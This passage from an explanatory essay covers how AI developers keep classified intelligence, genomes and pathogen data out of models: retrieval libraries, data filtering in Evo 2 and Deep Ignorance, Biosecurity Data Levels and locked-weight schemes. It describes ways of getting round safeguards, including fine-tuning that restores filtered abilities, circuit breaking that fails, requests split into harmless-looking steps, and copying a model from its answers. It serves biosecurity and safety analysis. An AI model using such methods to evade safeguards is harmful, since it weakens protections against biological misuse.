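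Separate models become impractical once access also depends on subject. With ten restricted subjects, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of access, and each would need its own model. With modules like FlexOlmo's, the agency would need only ten modules and could switch on the ones each analyst may use. The Iraq module would contain nothing from the China reports unless the same facts also appeared in the Iraq reports. However, Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo on ordinary text, not secrets.

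Looking up documents instead of training on them keeps their contents out of the model's weights. In German's description, the system first searches a private library that contains only documents the analyst may read, using meaning to find passages relevant to the analyst's question. It passes those passages to a commercial language model on a secure server. The model uses them to write its answer, and many systems then delete both the question and the answer.

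An agency can withdraw a document from this system by deleting it from the library, which is much easier than removing it from a model's weights. Many officials already use such systems. Ask Sage, which sells them, had 14,000 government teams as subscribers in April 2026. But the system can only use the passages it finds, so it might miss a pattern spread thinly over 50,000 reports that a trained model could have learned. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much."

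Collins (2026) reports in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* that the Air Force's AI strategy gives priority to automated multi-level security, which generally lets people with different clearances use one system while each sees only what they are allowed to see. This works best when every piece of information has a label, but a model's individual weights don't have labels.

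### Developments since March 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed publicly that any company has begun training on classified data. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers using the models and does not mention training them on classified data.

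Outsiders know little about the contracts' terms. In a July letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allow all lawful operational use. Warren (2026) asked for the full text but did not specifically ask about training on classified data.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, could make the clearance problem worse. It tells agencies to make their customized AI available across the national security agencies where possible, and orders several of them to begin exchanging data and models between separately secured networks within 120 days. The memorandum does not mention training on classified data, though it calls for a classified annex. If agencies do share models trained on secrets, each new group of users will need permission to read everything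 those models learned.

More facilities may become able to host such training. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos to run CoreWeave's cloud service inside the sealed facilities where agencies store and study classified intelligence.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests another reason to prefer libraries. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses, including mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. If Anthropic's model had been trained on classified reports, the Pentagon would have had to repeat that training with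 each replacement, whereas a library of documents works with any company's model.

### What the answers can carry out

Keeping the weights inside lets the owner cut off access at any time and slows bulk copying of data. Varga's genome differs from the standard reference genome at roughly four million places. If someone could get a model to reveal 100 of them in each answer, they would need about 40,000 answers for the full list, and the owner would probably notice. But a limit on the length or number of answers can't protect an informant's name or the 30 pairs of letters that are enough to identify Varga, because either fits on one line.

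Some of the information that leaves is meant to. NIH gives researchers access to genomes so that they can publish discoveries, such as a gene that makes porphyria more severe. Similarly, an intelligence analyst uses secret reports to write new ones for other people.

Those new reports need a classification too. If the analyst's assistant looked up three documents to write a paragraph, the paragraph can take the strictest classification among the three. But if a model wrote the paragraph from what it had learned from a million reports, nobody can easily tell which ones it drew on. The agency could give every answer the strictest classification in the training data, but then hardly anyone could read the analyst's work.

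## Pathogen data: whether the same controls can contain dangerous knowledge

Genomes and intelligence reports contain secrets about particular people. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may have no such secrets, but it may worry about what a model could learn to do from its data.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory has measured how 10,000 variants of a virus behave. It wants the software company to train a model that predicts how untested variants will behave, so that vaccine designers can prepare for them. Any one measurement would probably do no harm if it became public. But someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous could also use the model's predictions, and the model can make them even if it can't reproduce any of the measurements it was trained on.

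### Abilities that depend on virus data

The laboratory can control this ability through its data only if the ability depends on that data. The best evidence that it does comes from models trained on DNA and proteins.

Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, which is written in four letters, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. The larger one trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

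As intended, Evo 2 was bad at predicting the next letter in the excluded viruses. The developers also compared the probabilities it gives to mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 did about as well as leading protein models of a similar type. For proteins from viruses that infect people, they found no correlation between the probabilities and the measurements.

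*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of its training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus tests.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The loss was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect people and was greater in larger models.

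However, the ability can come back if someone trains the model on the missing data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training on virus sequences restored part of Evo 2's missing ability, though the model scored only 0.6 on one prediction task, where guessing would score 0.5. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored what their protein models had lost, and that the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model.

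These results give the laboratory good reason to guard its data, since an outsider who had the data might need little else to add the ability to a public model. But predicting how a protein behaves is still a long way from making a dangerous virus. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), note that anyone who retrained a model for this purpose would still face significant barriers to building and testing its designs.

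### Filtering text: the Deep Ignorance experiments

Language models can learn dangerous biology from ordinary text, such as research papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering such text out of the training data could keep a model from learning that biology, even if someone later tried to teach it to the model.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and removed 4.96% of all documents in that phase.

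O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, where the models rated each answer separately instead of comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

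The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, a method that takes a finished model and scrambles how it processes dangerous topics.

| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on ordinary text | Dangerous knowledge stayed low | The protection quickly wore off |
| Trained it further on threat-related text | It resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens | The protection failed far sooner |
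| Gave it a passage that contained the answer | It answered well | It usually failed to answer |
| Trained it further and gave it the passage | It answered well | It answered well |

The first row matters to an owner whose model will go to a company, because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. In the book experiments, fine-tuning brought back text that a model had been trained not to output, but a filtered model has much less for fine-tuning to bring back.

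The language models resisted 300 million tokens of retraining, while $80 of retraining was enough for the protein models. This may be because a protein model has already learned how proteins work in general and only has to extend this to a new family, whereas a language model has to learn many separate facts. The tests also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out a plan, so neither result is a reliable guide to the other kind of model.

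O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on documents with deliberately false information about biological threats. This had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to the documents' biological language helped the models guess.

The passage test shows that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, so a model that has never trained on the laboratory's measurements might still be able to work with a leaked copy. O'Brien and colleagues see this as useful in one way, because a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a database of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else, as intelligence agencies already do with their document libraries.

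### Biosecurity Data Levels

Developers now decide for themselves which virus data to leave out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues want common rules that apply before the data reaches developers. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much the data could help a model learn something dangerous.

| Level | Kind of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Anyone |
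| BDL-1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on what makes certain animal viruses a threat | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Users who pass advance screening, in a secure environment |

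The rules would cover only newly created data. An independent board would write them, and researchers would classify their data before collecting it. Local committees would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines because NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. They also want the rules to cover private companies, since many earlier US rules on risky research covered only government-funded scientists.

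*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the levels as a proposal.

For the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a trusted research environment, as they do for health records. Bloomfield and colleagues say that these environments should prevent the extraction of training data and, if a model has trained on highly hazardous data, of its "raw model weights" too. There is some precedent besides the NIH rule on genome models. The National Academies report that All of Us, a large NIH health study, lets researchers build models in its online workbench but not take them out.

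Yet Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the environment could specify "safety evaluations that must be performed before model extraction," meaning before the model is taken out. They do not explain how this fits with the ban. Perhaps the ban covers only models trained on the most hazardous data, and others can leave after an evaluation. The word "raw" also allows another reading, in which a model may move to an outside server where people can query it but not copy its weights.

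An evaluation can find only the abilities that somebody thinks to test, and the recipient can train the model further after it passes. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that evaluators should consider what a model could plausibly do with additional biological data, as well as what it can do now. Evaluators could do this by fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing that too.

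The laboratory could not get its model's weights back if it released them and somebody later found a dangerous use for the model. A ban on release therefore seems the safer rule for the top levels. Evaluations are better suited to models trained on less hazardous data, and to deciding who may query a model that stays inside the laboratory.

### Privacy tools applied to an ability

Differential privacy protects the laboratory's individual measurements but is designed to reveal the pattern they share. Suppose each of the 10,000 measurements is a number between 0 and 1, and the laboratory publishes their average. Changing one measurement can change the average by at most 0.0001, so noise of about that size is enough for ε = 1. If the true average is 0.62, the published figure might be 0.6201. Readers learn the average almost exactly from this figure, though they can't learn much about any one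 measurement.

Private training works similarly with more complicated patterns. The noise may make the model less accurate, particularly with so few measurements, but ε does not tell the laboratory what the model can do. The laboratory could instead treat all 10,000 measurements as one unit. At a small ε, the model would then have to be almost the same as one trained without any of them, which would be safe but pointless. (Protecting each measurement separately at ε = 2 gives a group privacy limit of 20,000 for the whole set, which is no protection at all.)

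Extraction tests can also be a poor guide to a model's ability. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller version of Evo 2 on DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small pieces of DNA found mostly in bacteria. They gave the model the beginning of a sequence many times and looked for continuations that kept coming out nearly the same. Of the 888 groups of such continuations they found, 85 (9.57%) matched at least 500 letters of the training data.

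Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so the model may sometimes have produced a match from a relative's sequence. After stricter checks, Mao and colleagues had 22 matches. When they excluded those that a close relative could explain, 11 or 4 remained, depending on how they defined a close relative.

By this test, Evo 2 leaks some of its training data. But that data is public, and the model performs poorly on the human-virus tasks that worried its developers. The laboratory's model, by contrast, could make accurate predictions about dangerous variants even if no measurements could be recovered from it.

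Membership tests, encryption and retraining against hidden records have the same limit, because none of them is meant to remove what the model has learned.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want secure environments to store, where feasible, summaries calculated from virus sequences instead of the sequences themselves. This resembles removing names from hospital notes. But a summary detailed enough to train a useful model may teach it the same dangerous ability the sequences would.

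Membership inference might even help the laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting fake records in the data so that the owner notices if a thief opens them. If a suspicious model appeared elsewhere, the laboratory could test whether it had trained on the fake records.

Output checks would need to change more. Staff who check health research hide small counts and usually let averages through. For the laboratory, the average may be the dangerous part, because a general finding about what makes a virus more harmful can help an attacker without revealing any single measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend limiting some outputs to aggregate figures or vetted summaries, but this limit alone would not be enough. The screening for biological hazards that they also recommend would have to catch such a finding.

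### What an export ban leaves open

If the weights stay inside, outsiders can't run the model freely or train it further. But the laboratory built the model so that vaccine designers could use its predictions, and a single prediction may be enough to help an attacker.

One way to manage this is to let approved users query the model through a service. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan by Carter and Butchello of the biosecurity organization NTI|bio to sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and check users more carefully at the higher ones. The developer keeps the weights, monitors how people use the model and can maintain its safeguards.

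Monitoring has limits because a vaccine designer and an attacker may ask the same question. The National Academies warn that people can also get around safeguards by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. The laboratory would therefore depend heavily on choosing its users well.

A user could also copy the ability by collecting the model's answers. For example, after training on Varga's record, the one-weight network multiplies earlier admissions by 3.8. Someone who asks about a patient with one earlier admission gets 3.8, the weight itself.

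The weights of larger models are harder to recover, but an imitator does not need them. To copy the porphyria clinic's kidney model, someone could send it 50,000 invented patient records, save the predicted risks, and train a new model to give the same answers. The copy might be less accurate, but it would run on the imitator's computer with no log or limit on its use. Protecting the real patients' records would not prevent this, because the imitator would not need them.

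A cap on queries works better against imitation than against the theft of one short secret. At 100 queries a day, asking about 50,000 patients would take 500 days, unless several users worked together. The owner could also give less detailed answers, so that an imitator would usually need more queries. A risk given as a whole percentage has 101 possible values and carries up to 6.7 bits of information, while "high" or "low" carries at most one bit. But vaccine designers might need the detail too.

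Theft is the remaining danger. At two bytes per weight, the larger version of Evo 2 is 80 GB and fits on a memory stick. Bloomfield and colleagues propose physical security keys, access logs and software to detect unusual activity. These measures have to protect the data as well as the model. If fine-tuning other models takes as few resources as it did for the protein models, stolen measurements could be almost as useful as stolen weights, and 10,000 measurements could fit in an email.

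### Public weights with a locked ability

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, propose a model that anyone can download, with some abilities available only to people who have a secret key. They mention advanced virology research as an ability a developer might want to restrict.

The key is a list of weights to swap. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results. For inputs of 2 and 4, it gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. If the key swaps the two weights, the same model gives 5 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 22.

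In the real models, the key rearranges about 5% of the weights. The developer first trains the model on public text in both arrangements, then trains it on the private data in the secret arrangement, changing only the weights that the key can move. A penalty keeps the public arrangement from changing much.

El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. One model recalled all the facts in 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. In another test, a model learned Spanish only in its secret arrangement.

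The researchers then attacked the model that knew the biographies. Training the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and someone with 85% of the key could recover almost nothing. However, the researchers do not prove mathematically that the method is secure, and the private training left traces that partly showed which weights the key moves.

The biography test is also better evidence about facts than about abilities. Knowing facts about 200 invented people does not help anyone guess facts about another 200. An ability such as Spanish follows patterns, so an attacker with other Spanish texts could presumably teach it to the public arrangement without the key. Similarly, an attacker with suitable virus data could fine-tune the public model on that data and would not need the key.

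A leaked key would also be a serious problem. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could use the key to unlock the restricted ability, and the developer could not make their copies require a new one. The key takes up only about 13 kilobytes for the larger test model, and El Feghali and colleagues estimate 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights. The method is therefore a poor substitute for an export ban on the most dangerous models. The developer could instead put the ability in a separate module, as in FlexOlmo, and never publish that module.

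### Objections to restricting the data

The National Academies say it is not feasible to identify in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, for example, how to make a virus more harmful, but still let it recognize that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hold back research. The Academies instead recommend creating more high-quality public data for biological AI.

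Bloomfield and colleagues reply that their restrictions would be narrow and that approved researchers could still use the data. They present the levels as hypotheses and ask for experiments to test them. Maiwald and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Filtering did little harm to work on other proteins, but it most harmed predictions about human viruses, which vaccine researchers need.

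Another objection is that much of the data is already public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the people behind the BDL proposal, accepts that others can fine-tune a model on data that its developers left out. The levels would not remove that data from the internet.

Controls could still matter for future experiments, particularly those that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Such experiments take money and expertise, so Bloomfield and colleagues argue that their results may be easier to control than computers or code, which are widely available. But this would work only if other countries with major laboratories adopted similar rules. Otherwise, a dataset restricted in one country could be openly available in another.

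Models might also learn dangerous abilities from unrestricted data. Trump and colleagues warn that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may contribute to them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that some models can already predict from sequences alone, without laboratory measurements, how well viruses function. If models become good enough at this, the levels would need revision.

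*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* adds that filtered models may already contain some relevant information, which simple methods can bring out. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that strict filtering became more effective as models grew, at least up to 3 billion weights. If larger models could easily fill in the missing knowledge, one would expect filtering to become less effective with size.

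Restrictions could also do harm at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

The BDL proposal would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, officials did not know how far the new coronavirus would spread, and an expert panel might not yet have met. The article therefore calls for exceptions that take effect without long deliberation. An automatic rule would be faster, but the data would stay public after the outbreak, so a false alarm could permanently release something dangerous.

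Finally, secure computing costs money. Bloomfield and colleagues say existing trusted research environments work at scale, but not for large AI training runs. They want Congress to fund a shared environment with enough computing power for AI, so that small laboratories can comply. User fees could help cover its running costs.

Working in the secure environment might cost less than this suggests. Evo 2's developers compared the training speed of different designs on 1,024 graphics chips, far more than most secure environments have. But the vaccine laboratory could bring in a public model and fine-tune it on the 10,000 measurements instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning takes little computing power, which is why a leak of the data would be so dangerous, but it would also make it cheaper for approved researchers to work inside the environment.
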